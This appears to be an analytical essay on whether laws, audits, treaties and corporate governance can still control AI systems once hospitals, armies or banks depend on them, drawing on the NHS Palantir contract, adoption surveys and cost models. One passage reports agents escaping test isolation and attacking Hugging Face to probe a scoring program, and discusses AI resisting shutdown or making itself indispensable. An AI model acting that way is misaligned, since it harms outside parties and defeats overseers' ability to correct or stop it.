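# Can law and institutions control an AI system that the economy and the state depend on?

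## What would it mean for law to bind an AI system that institutions depend on?

AI governance is the set of laws, inspections, international agreements and company policies through which people try to control how others build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it rests on the assumption that an authority can take a system out of service as a last resort. That assumption weakens when a health service, an army or a bank relies on the system for work it cannot easily do another way. The authority still has the legal right to withdraw the system, but doing so would harm the institution and the people it serves.

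Britain faced this difficulty in November 2026. The National Health Service (NHS) in England links patient and hospital data through a Federated Data Platform, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, a consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023 for up to seven years, with the NHS committed only to the first three, up to March 2027. Ministers could trigger a break clause in February 2027, and Labour MPs, medical unions and activists pressed them to cut ties. A review concluded that removing Palantir and switching supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Announcing that Palantir would stay until 2029, the health minister James Frith told MPs, "We must avoid over-dependence."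 *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a tender for the next contract will open in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months.

NHS England had foreseen the danger. Its protections against lock-in include exit planning, export of data at any time, terms for moving the service to another supplier, and in-house staff who can run the core services. Step-in rights let the NHS take control of the service in an extreme event. Ministers judged that four months was too short even with these protections.

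### The parties and the four kinds of control

The Federated Data Platform does a fairly narrow job. A general AI system is an AI model that can be used for many tasks, together with the software, tools and access through which it acts. Examples include the products that OpenAI builds around its GPT models and Anthropic builds around its Claude models. Because the same system can draft letters in one department and write code in another, an institution may come to depend on it in many places without anyone deciding that it should.

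The developer trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer, which might be a hospital trust or a ministry, uses it in its own work or products. A cloud provider often owns the data centres where the model runs and can cut off access. The regulator is the public body that supervises these companies and can punish them. A government may be both deployer and regulator, needing the system while one of its agencies considers whether to stop it.

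The four kinds of control are laws, audits, treaties and corporate governance. Laws are the most familiar. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or something like it. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether a company meets stated rules. Audits can also examine the customer, as in the National Audit Office's review of the NHS platform's rollout and costs, which The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* mentions. Treaties commit states to one another, as with the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. Corporate governance is how a developer restrains itself, through its board, its ownership and its safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards each danger requires.

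*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed what forty of these instruments, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none of those fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The leading developers' own frameworks had no provisions for halting a model already running.

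### Three senses of "bind"

A rule can bind an AI system in three senses, which are easy to run together:

- Coverage: the rule applies to the system, and some person or company answers for it.
- Compliance: the developer and the deployers do what the rule requires.
- Enforceability: an authority can make them do it against their resistance, by fines, by restrictions and finally by withdrawal, which means ending the use of a system already in service, whether by shutdown, loss of access or phase-out.

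Good compliance is weak evidence of enforceability, since a company may follow a rule only for as long as following it is cheap.

Britain's grid operator is an example of how a law can cover a purchase without being enforceable. The Procurement Act 2023 applies to the operator's purchases but exempts those where technical reasons rule out competition. The operator awarded Palantir a contract under that exemption, and reportedly said that its critical processes now rely too heavily on the company for it to run a competition. The account is third-hand, since europeanpowell's newsletter post *One end date is not an exit* takes it from a trade site that cites the Financial Times. If it is right, the operator may have complied with the Act even though Palantir no longer faced the threat of losing the work to a competitor. The Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's products from its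 systems within 180 days included a similar exemption. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes it as covering critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

Perez argues more broadly that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice that requires more than a switch. Someone has to decide what can be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. To measure how often stops happen, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez had the models code whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

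The NHS decision fits neither heading well. Ministers had the authority, and according to NHS England, the contract provided the means to migrate, but they thought they could not get a replacement in time. Perez's framework can account for this because it considers whether a stop would itself cause collateral harm. An assessment that only counts missing powers and missing means of stopping a system will tend to overlook it.

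### Core, surroundings and indispensability

A rule can apply to a general AI system's core or to its surroundings. The core is the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds), its training process and its built-in behaviour. The surroundings are whatever the model needs or acts through, such as chips, data centres, power, cloud access, credentials, contracts and the organisations that use it. A law forbidding a developer to train some ability into a model applies to the core. Revoking an agent's credentials, cutting its access to tools or disabling the chips it runs on affects the surroundings, and Perez counts all three among the possible ways to stop an agent.

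The NHS contract makes a roughly similar division. Palantir keeps the intellectual property in Foundry, the existing product on which the platform is built. NHS England owns the data model and the tools it commissioned, hospitals decide who has access, and patient records stay in separate systems. The NHS thus controlled much of what surrounds Palantir's product, but ministers still concluded that it could not do without that product at four months' notice.

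A system is indispensable when removing it would do serious harm because no substitute could take over its work soon enough. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) draws on older research on infrastructure for a similar test: a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, when taking part depends on access to it, and when replacing it would cause significant disruption. These are all matters of degree.

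The degree depends on three quantities: the amount *c* an institution loses for each month without the system, the number of months *T* it takes to arrange a substitute, and the number of months' warning *N* it gets. The disruption cost, meaning what the institution loses while it replaces the system, is roughly *c* × (*T* − *N*), or zero if *N* is at least *T*. For the NHS platform, *N* was four months and the tender alone would take 18, which leaves a gap of at least 14 months.

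The gap depends heavily on the contract's terms, though. According to europeanpowell, the campaign group Foxglove says that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS ends the deal. That would lengthen the warning to 28 months and close the gap. The support could run from March 2027 to March 2029, which is also when the extended contract ends according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. If Foxglove reads the terms correctly, the NHS could have given notice and kept the platform running for just as long, so disruption alone does not explain the decision to extend. The new date is also tight, because an 18-month tender would have to open by September 2027 to finish in time. The contract as signed allows two further one-year extensions.

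Dependence on a system also varies within one customer and between customers of the same supplier. The Week, citing the London Review of Books, reports that 52 of the 139 NHS trusts officially "live" on the platform in June used none of its apps. Those trusts would presumably lose little if it were withdrawn. Britain's housing ministry replaced Palantir's software for its Homes for Ukraine scheme with an in-house system, which it says has saved millions of pounds (Dark, 2026, *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*). Claims that a system cannot be removed therefore need checking, especially when they come from people who want to keep it.

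### Who or what makes use of the dependence

Dependence can weaken control in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A developer that knows its customer cannot leave can use that bargaining power to ask for a higher price, looser terms or gentler rules. Dark, who campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, describes how such a position can arise: Palantir took on the Homes for Ukraine work for free in 2022, and the price passed £10 million within two years. Palantir's bargaining power was limited in that case because the ministry could build its own system. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that procurement procedures are badly suited to evaluating AI systems, so customers exert little discipline on vendors even before lock-in. It adds that when penalties depend on detection, a vendor has reason to be less open whenever openness would gain it less from extra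 customers than it risks in extra fines. Competition and better contract terms are the natural remedies.

Dependence can also protect a system without anyone intending it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, describes human controllers who see that they should take a system offline but do not. They may fear losing revenue or disrupting a critical service, face pressure from powerful investors, or be slow to admit that a project on which they staked their reputations has gone wrong. Because this can happen without any threat from the developer, weakening the developer's bargaining power would not help much. The institution needs a tested fallback, either another system or people who can do the work.

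The last possibility is that an AI system itself exploits the dependence, for example by making itself harder to replace or by persuading its overseers that they cannot manage without it. So far this concern is mainly theoretical. Perez reviews the argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, because continuing to operate is useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or sometimes try to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

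AI agents have evaded controls in practice, but that is different from exploiting an institution's reliance on them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability got round the barriers meant to isolate them, and some 700 attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had no leverage over an institution that needed them. If a system did acquire such leverage, the safeguards would have to work without its cooperation, so most of them would have to be outside the system.

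### Doubts about law's capacity

Some people think existing law is enough if regulators enforce it, since regulators already hold firms responsible for outcomes, even when an autonomous system did the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts this at first sight, but notes that enforcement policies often only require a firm that followed the guidance to correct the fault for the future. Since no governance system prevents every failure, a regulator also struggles to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. In practice, the firm's duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

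History supports this view. Perez thinks that AI needs new stopping duties, but also traces a long record of legal power over machines in operation, from the brakes that Congress required on interstate trains in 1893 to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. Airlines depended on the 737 MAX, but they had other types of aircraft to fly while it was grounded.

A second view is that dependence deprives formal authority of practical force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a moderate version of this view, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access to a system but finds intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. As people lose the knowledge to do the work themselves, replacing the system takes longer. On this view, the test of control is whether the organisation could reverse the delegation in practice. The same work says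 that organisations can avoid this outcome through independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures. NHS England's explainer lists annual tests of recovery from an outage, but for leaving the supplier it lists only plans and contract terms.

The most radical doubt comes from the philosophy of law. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that law sorts conduct into legal and illegal, and that autonomous AI increasingly falls outside both categories. When companies scrape the internet for training data, they call it lawful and copyright holders call it unlawful, but both sides agree that the categories apply. Veitch argues that the categories fit poorly when the trained system later acts by itself, because it is not a legal person and no sanction can motivate it. He calls its power "a-legal", the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for acts that resist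 both labels. Veitch also denies that law was ever a dependable check on the powerful. Until the 1990s English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence, and in 2008 taxpayers paid for the failures of banks that were "too big to fail". He expects AI to receive the same protection once its collapse becomes unthinkable.

Veitch considers the objection that English law did change and could change again, but replies that holding AI power to account would mean giving up property, individual legal personality and other elements on which the capitalist economy rests. His own example undermines this reply, since English law abolished the husband's immunity and kept all of those elements. The argument from a-legality also proves less than it seems. Veitch writes that applying law to an autonomous system is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. But the horse has never had to understand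 the law, because courts can make its owner pay, and developers, deployers and cloud providers are all legal persons with money to lose. Veitch also discusses agents that run on decentralised networks and have no identifiable owner, and his argument is stronger for them.

His point about dependence holds despite these objections because it does not rely on the idea of a-legality. In 2008, banks were legal persons under detailed regulation, and governments still rescued them.

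## How dependent are institutions on AI systems today?

AI systems have rarely faced a test of their importance like the one banks faced in 2008. Most published figures measure how many organisations use AI. It is much harder to find out how much those organisations depend on it, meaning what they would lose without it. That also varies with how many systems become unavailable. A company that loses one model may be able to switch to another from the same developer within a day, while one that lost every general AI system at once might have to rely on its own staff alone.

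### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether they used AI in any of their business functions in the previous two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, 17.3 percent said yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

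An earlier change of wording had a larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and that September about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. By February 2026, Willison calculates, around 30 percent of such firms reported using AI in some business function. Adoption was already growing, but much of the increase probably came from counting peripheral tasks, such as drafting emails. Use also varies widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 39.7 percent for the information sector in early May, 33.9 percent for finance and insurance, and about 14 percent for retail.

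Other surveys produce much higher shares, largely because they reach different people. The financial platform Ramp tracks payments by more than 85,000 American companies, but its customers are unusually digital, according to Inc. Russia, which relays its October figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of all businesses paying for AI in September at more than half, a figure that appears to come from the same customers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed small firms for a report summarised in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Goldman Sachs surveyed alumni of its own small-business programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). For *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues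 (2026) asked 1,719 people about the organisations they work for.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 (Kent Applied) | US businesses with employees | 24.6% |
| Ramp, October 2026 (Inc. Russia) | Ramp's customers | 56.8% pay for it |
| Chamber of Commerce, 2026 (Texas Border Business) | Small US businesses | 66% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 (The Tribune) | Alumni of its programme | 86% |
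| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | People reporting on their organisations | Nearly 90% |

In the McKinsey survey, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent the year before. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, and scaling means going beyond experiments and pilots. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had contributed to earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025.

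### From use to loss

The flat earnings figure does not show that firms could give up AI with little loss. It compares a firm today with the same firm before it adopted AI. The loss from removing AI depends on what the firm could still do without it, and the firm may have changed since adopting it.

Suppose a firm earned 100 a month before it adopted an AI system and earns 103 with it. If it kept its old staff and software, losing the system would cost it about 3 a month. If it dismissed the staff and let the software lapse, it might earn only 90 a month until it replaced them, and its monthly loss, the quantity *c* in the disruption cost, would be 13. The firm would report the same gain of 3 to McKinsey in both cases, and a firm with no earnings gain could still have a large *c*.

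Changes in staffing and working methods are better evidence of how deeply institutions depend on AI than adoption is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses survey data from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to assist with tasks. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Most adopters therefore probably still employed the people who had done the work before and might have been able to fall back on them, though this was untested.

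The firms that matter most to this question use AI far more than the average firm. In the same data, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were also more likely to have cut jobs. Very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported use rates of 50 to 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for all firms. Spending on AI is even more concentrated in Ramp's data. The median company spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the median among the top 1 percent was about $10,200, more than 600 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1 percent of the firms in the sample account for 80 percent of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of these firms are technology companies, financial firms and venture-backed start-ups.

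Spending is also an imperfect measure of how deeply a firm depends on AI. According to Inc. Russia, the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21 percent in a single month, so a firm could rely on AI more while paying less. Customer service departments often choose cheaper models, yet their share of AI spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Losing AI could disrupt a company that answers most of its customers through a cheap chatbot more than one whose engineers spend heavily on experiments.

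Managers may also not know how much their staff rely on AI, which would make it hard to arrange a fallback. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms that reported using AI in a Census survey at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41 percent of individuals who said in another survey that they used generative AI for work. Firm size could explain much of the difference, since weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18 percent to 32. But the Census researchers also found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it.

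The Chamber of Commerce survey came closest to asking businesses directly what losing AI would do to them. Among small businesses that use AI, 78 percent said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75 percent said it would hurt their bottom line. Those answers are predictions, and the Chamber has an interest in showing that restrictions hurt businesses. Slower growth is also less harmful than an interruption of existing work. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18 percent of the small firms using AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations, which suggests a shallower dependence.

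### What could take a lost system's place

Depth also depends on *T*, how soon a substitute could take over. If the lost system is a single model, published evidence suggests that even a customer who loses the best one can usually find something close to it, often from a competitor. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score of model performance. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical model kept it for about seven weeks.

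Open weights also protect deployers against losing access, since they can keep running a downloaded model whatever its developer or a government decides. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this measure, an institution that lost every closed model would be left with the performance available a few months earlier, which would be an inconvenience for most office work.

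The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores. The lag also differs by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The leading open model in that area is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A defence ministry or a bank may be unwilling to use a Chinese model even though nobody can withdraw it.

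An open model also needs computers to run on. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, because foreign companies own or control much of the rest. A British hospital could hold its own copy of a model and still depend on a foreign company for the computers to run it.

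How replaceable a system is therefore depends on how much disappears at once:

- One model: several others perform about as well, including older models from the same developer.
- One developer: competitors are close behind, but the customer has to move its contracts, data connections and security approvals. Inc. Russia reports that 44.8 percent of the paying firms in Ramp's data use Anthropic's models and 40.6 percent use OpenAI's. Firms that already pay both could presumably move faster.
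- All American developers: Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
- General AI systems as a whole: the substitutes are older software and people, and the customer may have given up both.

Competition among developers can therefore make individual models easier to replace and still leave institutions more dependent on AI in general, because a wider choice of good models encourages them to build more of their work around AI. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. Such an organisation depends less on software vendors but may come to depend more on having some coding agent available, especially if nobody on its staff knows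 the code well enough to maintain it by hand.

Benchmarks also measure only part of *T*. They indicate whether a model of similar ability exists, but not how long an institution needs to buy it, connect it to its records, check its errors, obtain approvals and retrain staff. Two models with equal scores can fail on different cases, so a bank that has validated one for screening loan applications would have to validate the other too. When a system needs recertification, as a military system might, the checking can take far longer than the switch itself. At the recent pace, the lead on Epoch's index would change about eleven times during the NHS's 18-month tender.

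### What interruptions have shown

Two episodes in the summer of 2026 might have shown the effects of losing access to AI systems. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to roughly twenty partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* puts the two delays at 18 and 12 days and describes them as the measured effect of a dependency that no British contract can remove.

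Those numbers measure time without access rather than losses, which seem to have been small. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, describes the disruption from the Anthropic order as minimal, since Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and Anthropic had shared Mythos 5 only with selected institutions. Few customers had time to build anything around either model. In OpenAI's case, most customers were waiting for something they had never used. Institutions refused a new tool miss whatever they would have gained from it, but losing a tool already in use can stop their existing work. Key suggests that failures at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which have disrupted banks and government services, are a better comparison. But those failures usually end once engineers repair the fault, whereas a government order may have no end date.

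The same distinction affects the estimate that the British government ordered after the June suspension. The Financial Times reported in August that ministers had told the business department to estimate the economic damage if the United States blocked access to new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays the story, says that officials also wanted to assess cybersecurity risks and expected to finish within weeks. It gives no figure, and it is unclear whether the government has since published one. Such an estimate would mainly cover innovation that Britain missed. The cost of removing models already used in British companies and hospitals could be much larger or much smaller, and would need a separate calculation.

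Official concern about dependence on AI has grown faster than efforts to measure it. In July a House of Commons committee warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). In August the University of Surrey published a paper urging the government to add the loss of frontier AI to its risk registers and to negotiate guaranteed access with other governments. In October the government's science advisers proposed exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports. Such a model might serve as a fallback if the public services had already tested it in their own work.

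In finance, the worry is that many institutions rely on the same few suppliers, so the withdrawal of one would affect them all at once. The law firm CMS describes repeated warnings in a British plan about financial institutions' growing dependence on a small number of cloud and AI providers. CMS also cites a Reuters report that many large British banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos while American institutions had it. The British banks evidently managed without Mythos, but that does not show whether they could manage without the AI they already use. Even if each bank could replace its own system fairly easily, there would still be a risk of shared failure, because they would all be looking for a replacement at the same time.

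### Where AI may already be indispensable

Software development at the companies that spend the most on AI is the work most likely to depend on it. Engineering departments accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose in October. Even this work doesn't seem to depend on any single model, since a competitor's coding agent could quickly take over much of it. Losing all coding agents at once would be more serious, but human engineers could still do part of the work, more slowly.

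Large financial firms come next, because they use AI more than most and have to validate what they use. Armed forces may belong in the same group, since the exemption in the Pentagon's March order implies that officials thought there might be no substitute available for some critical work. Dependence is plausible in both cases, but there are still no figures for *c* and *T*.

Health care is harder to classify. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* lists hospitals among the British users that could lose access to American models. The NHS data platform is a poor guide to dependence on general AI systems because its job is fairly narrow. In the United States, 63 percent of health care and social assistance businesses told the Census Bureau in early autumn that they had used no AI in the previous two weeks. Nursing and residential homes used it at about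 half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. A clinic that uses AI to draft letters could go back to writing them without it.

On present evidence, most retailers and small businesses do not meet the definition of dependence. Neither do most uses of AI for writing and searching for information, the most common tasks in the Census data. This assessment could be wrong where dependence is indirect. For example, a hospital that buys no AI may still use scheduling software that relies on an AI developer's model, and surveys of the hospital would not record that.

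Calculating the disruption cost for a whole sector requires knowing how long institutions would take to recover and how much skill their staff have lost. Individual institutions could measure their own disruption more easily. A bank could run one department for a week without its AI tools and another week with a competing supplier's model, and record the errors, delays and overtime. Financial supervisors, who already have rules for suppliers that many banks share, could ask for the results.

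## Why would dependence weaken enforcement?

A financial supervisor who knew what a bank would lose without its AI tools could weigh that loss against the harm the tools might do. As a system becomes harder to replace, the loss from withdrawing it grows, while the harm from keeping it may stay the same. An authority that would once have acted then has reason to hold back, even if the law has not changed.

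### When withdrawal is worth its cost

A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let *H* be the expected harm that a withdrawal would prevent, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Without notice, the disruption cost is simply *c* × *T*, here society's daily loss times the days needed for a replacement, so withdrawal makes sense only if

*H* > *c* × *T*

Suppose that leaving an AI system in service carries an expected harm of $2 billion, and each day without it costs $50 million. Withdrawing it is then worthwhile only if a replacement takes less than 40 days. Withdrawal would cost $0.5 billion if a replacement took 10 days, but $15 billion if it took 300 days. In the second case, the authority would do less damage by leaving a dangerous system running.

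Officials may hold back sooner than the model predicts, because withdrawal is certain to cause disruption and the public would blame them for it. The $2 billion, by contrast, might represent a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, which probably won't happen and which people would blame mainly on the developer.

Giving notice can reverse the result. Suppose the $2 billion of expected harm builds up evenly over 1,000 days. An authority that announces the withdrawal 300 days ahead accepts $0.6 billion of harm while it waits, and prevents the other $1.4 billion without disruption if the replacement is ready on time. A phase-out can be sensible when an immediate withdrawal is not, and British ministers chose something similar for the NHS platform. But a phase-out offers little protection against a system that might cause a disaster next week.

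Competition between developers shortens *T*, since rival models are usually close behind the best one. But withdrawing one system prevents little harm if its customers switch to rivals with the same fault.

An authority can also restrict part of a system. Suppose one function, such as moving money without human approval, accounts for 80 percent of the expected harm but only 5 percent of the daily loss. Disabling it for 300 days would cost $0.75 billion and prevent $1.6 billion of harm. This works only where the dangerous function is separate from the useful ones, which is harder in a general AI system because the same ability to find flaws in software helps both a bank's security team and a criminal.

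Fines can punish a developer without interrupting its system, and they may be enough for many violations. However, a developer whose customers cannot leave may pass part of a fine on to them through higher prices. A fine large enough to bankrupt the developer could also shut down the system, unless someone else could keep it running.

### How a developer may respond

A developer can compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected penalty for omitting it. Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million, the authority has an even chance of discovering that it is missing, and withdrawal of the system would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. Omitting the safeguard would then cost $500 million on average, so the developer installs it. If the developer expects a $100 million fine instead of withdrawal, the average cost of omitting it falls to $50 million, and compliance no longer pays.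 Withdrawal is then no longer a credible threat, because the developer doesn't expect the authority to carry it out.

The developer also gains from making *T* longer. Proprietary data formats, or staff who know only one product, can push a system past the 40-day mark. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* notes in its literature review that economists have found competition for customers who face switching costs tends to follow an "invest then harvest" pattern. A company first spends money to win customers, and later profits from their difficulty in leaving. A developer might treat safety similarly, complying generously while its customers still have a choice.

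Economists call the authority's problem time inconsistency. A government may have good reason to announce a policy and, once others have acted, good reason to abandon it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using houses on a flood plain as one example. A government that doesn't want anyone to build there might announce that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses are built, protecting them is worth the expense. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

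A regulator's threat to withdraw an AI system encourages the developer to be careful before hospitals or ministries adopt the system. Once they depend on it, the threat can fail because withdrawing the system would do more harm than good. This can happen even if the regulator is neither weak nor dishonest and fully meant the threat when making it.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by binding themselves to rules than by deciding each case as it arises. A law might require withdrawing an AI system after certain violations, but a legislature facing 300 days of disruption could amend it or grant an exemption. Forbidding houses on the flood plain is more reliable than promising not to protect them once they are built. Similarly, a law could limit how much critical work an institution hands to an AI system before it has a fallback. Such limits are easiest to impose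 early, when regulators know least about the harms, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

The threat of withdrawal is more credible if the regulator expects to use it again. A regulator that supervises twenty developers might accept a net loss in one case to convince the other nineteen that it will act. If replacement took 50 days in the invented case, withdrawal would cost $0.5 billion more than it saved, and better compliance by other developers could make up for that. If replacement took 300 days, the net loss would be $13 billion, which would be much harder to justify to the people who bear it.

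Developers also depend on governments. They need permits for data centres, connections to the power grid and access to advanced chips, and many want public contracts. A government can refuse a new permit without interrupting any existing service, so that threat can stay credible after the threat of withdrawal no longer is. This power belongs mainly to the countries where developers build and run their systems. Britain, for example, cannot refuse a permit for a data centre in Texas. Even the developer's home government may hesitate to refuse a permit if its armed forces want the next model.

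### Business pressure without a threat

The withdrawal model assumes an authority that weighs losses to society as a whole. Elected governments must also consider how those losses will affect their support. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this concern deters many reforms before anyone lobbies against them. Governments in market economies rely on businesses to invest and hire. If a reform makes investment less attractive, businesses invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment follows automatically from firms' ordinary decisions.

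Withdrawing a widely used AI system would expose a government to this kind of punishment. Thousands of firms that had broken no rule would lose a tool they relied on, and some would cut investment or jobs. The government could foresee this even if the developer said nothing, so the system would be protected without anyone arranging it.

People who depend on AI could come to protect it more deliberately. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies' workers, service firms, infrastructure providers and others whose livelihoods depend on the industry's expansion. With money and common interests, such a bloc could defend AI systems politically and make further dependence seem normal. Jedlička thinks an opposing bloc is equally plausible, made up of people who experience AI mainly as the loss of a job or of control over their lives.

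Business does not always win. Governments have imposed pollution limits, safety standards and taxes that companies said would ruin them. Lindblom's mechanism is probably strongest when the economic losses come within months and the harm from inaction is uncertain or years away. Many decisions about AI would fit that description.

### Less monitoring behind the same paperwork

Dependence can also reduce what an authority finds out. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* sets out a formal account of this, as a game between a developer and a deployer:

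1. The developer chooses how open its system will be to inspection, *t*, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, *e*.
2. The deployer sees both choices. It adopts the system if *t* meets a minimum set by procurement rules, and then decides how closely to monitor it, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk without any precautions. The regulator can penalise the developer only if there is usable evidence, which appears with probability 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*). The constants *α* and *β* measure how much openness and monitoring each help to produce evidence.

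The switching cost, *s*, represents lock-in. With evidence of a fault, the deployer can recover a share *δ*/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *δ* is the share it could recover if switching were free. A higher switching cost therefore reduces what the deployer gains from proving that the system is faulty, so it monitors less. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which lowers the penalty the developer can expect, so the developer puts less effort into prevention.

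As the deployer becomes more dependent, the developer's openness stays at the procurement minimum, because going further would cost money and expose the developer to more penalties. The documentation therefore looks the same even though harm becomes more likely. The paper's term for meeting the visible requirement while doing too little to prevent harm is "proxy compliance".

In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without precautions. With a high switching cost (*s* = 9) and no independent audits, the developer's precautions reduce it only to 0.37. Cutting the switching cost to 1 reduces it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits as well reduces it to zero. Setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations, without audits, still gives a probability of about 0.21. Lock-in therefore increases the risk of harm, but weak detection would leave some risk even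 without lock-in.

The model's most hopeful result is that enough independent auditing can overcome any degree of lock-in, but this assumes that the regulator imposes the penalty whenever it has evidence and that the penalty does not shrink as dependence grows. The withdrawal model gives reason to doubt both assumptions. In the numerical example, audits must add about 0.42 to the developer's exposure to enforcement to eliminate harm. If dependence halved the penalty, they would have to add about 1.02. The exposure index need not be a probability, but if it is read as one, even audits that detected every violation would not be enough.

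The example's numbers are illustrative. The model also covers one developer at one point in time and takes the switching cost as given, so it leaves out competition, reputation and any attempt by the developer to deepen lock-in. But we can test its main prediction, which is that when a new rule makes it easier to change suppliers, deployers will monitor their existing systems more closely and developers will fix more faults.

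### Delegation that nobody can reverse

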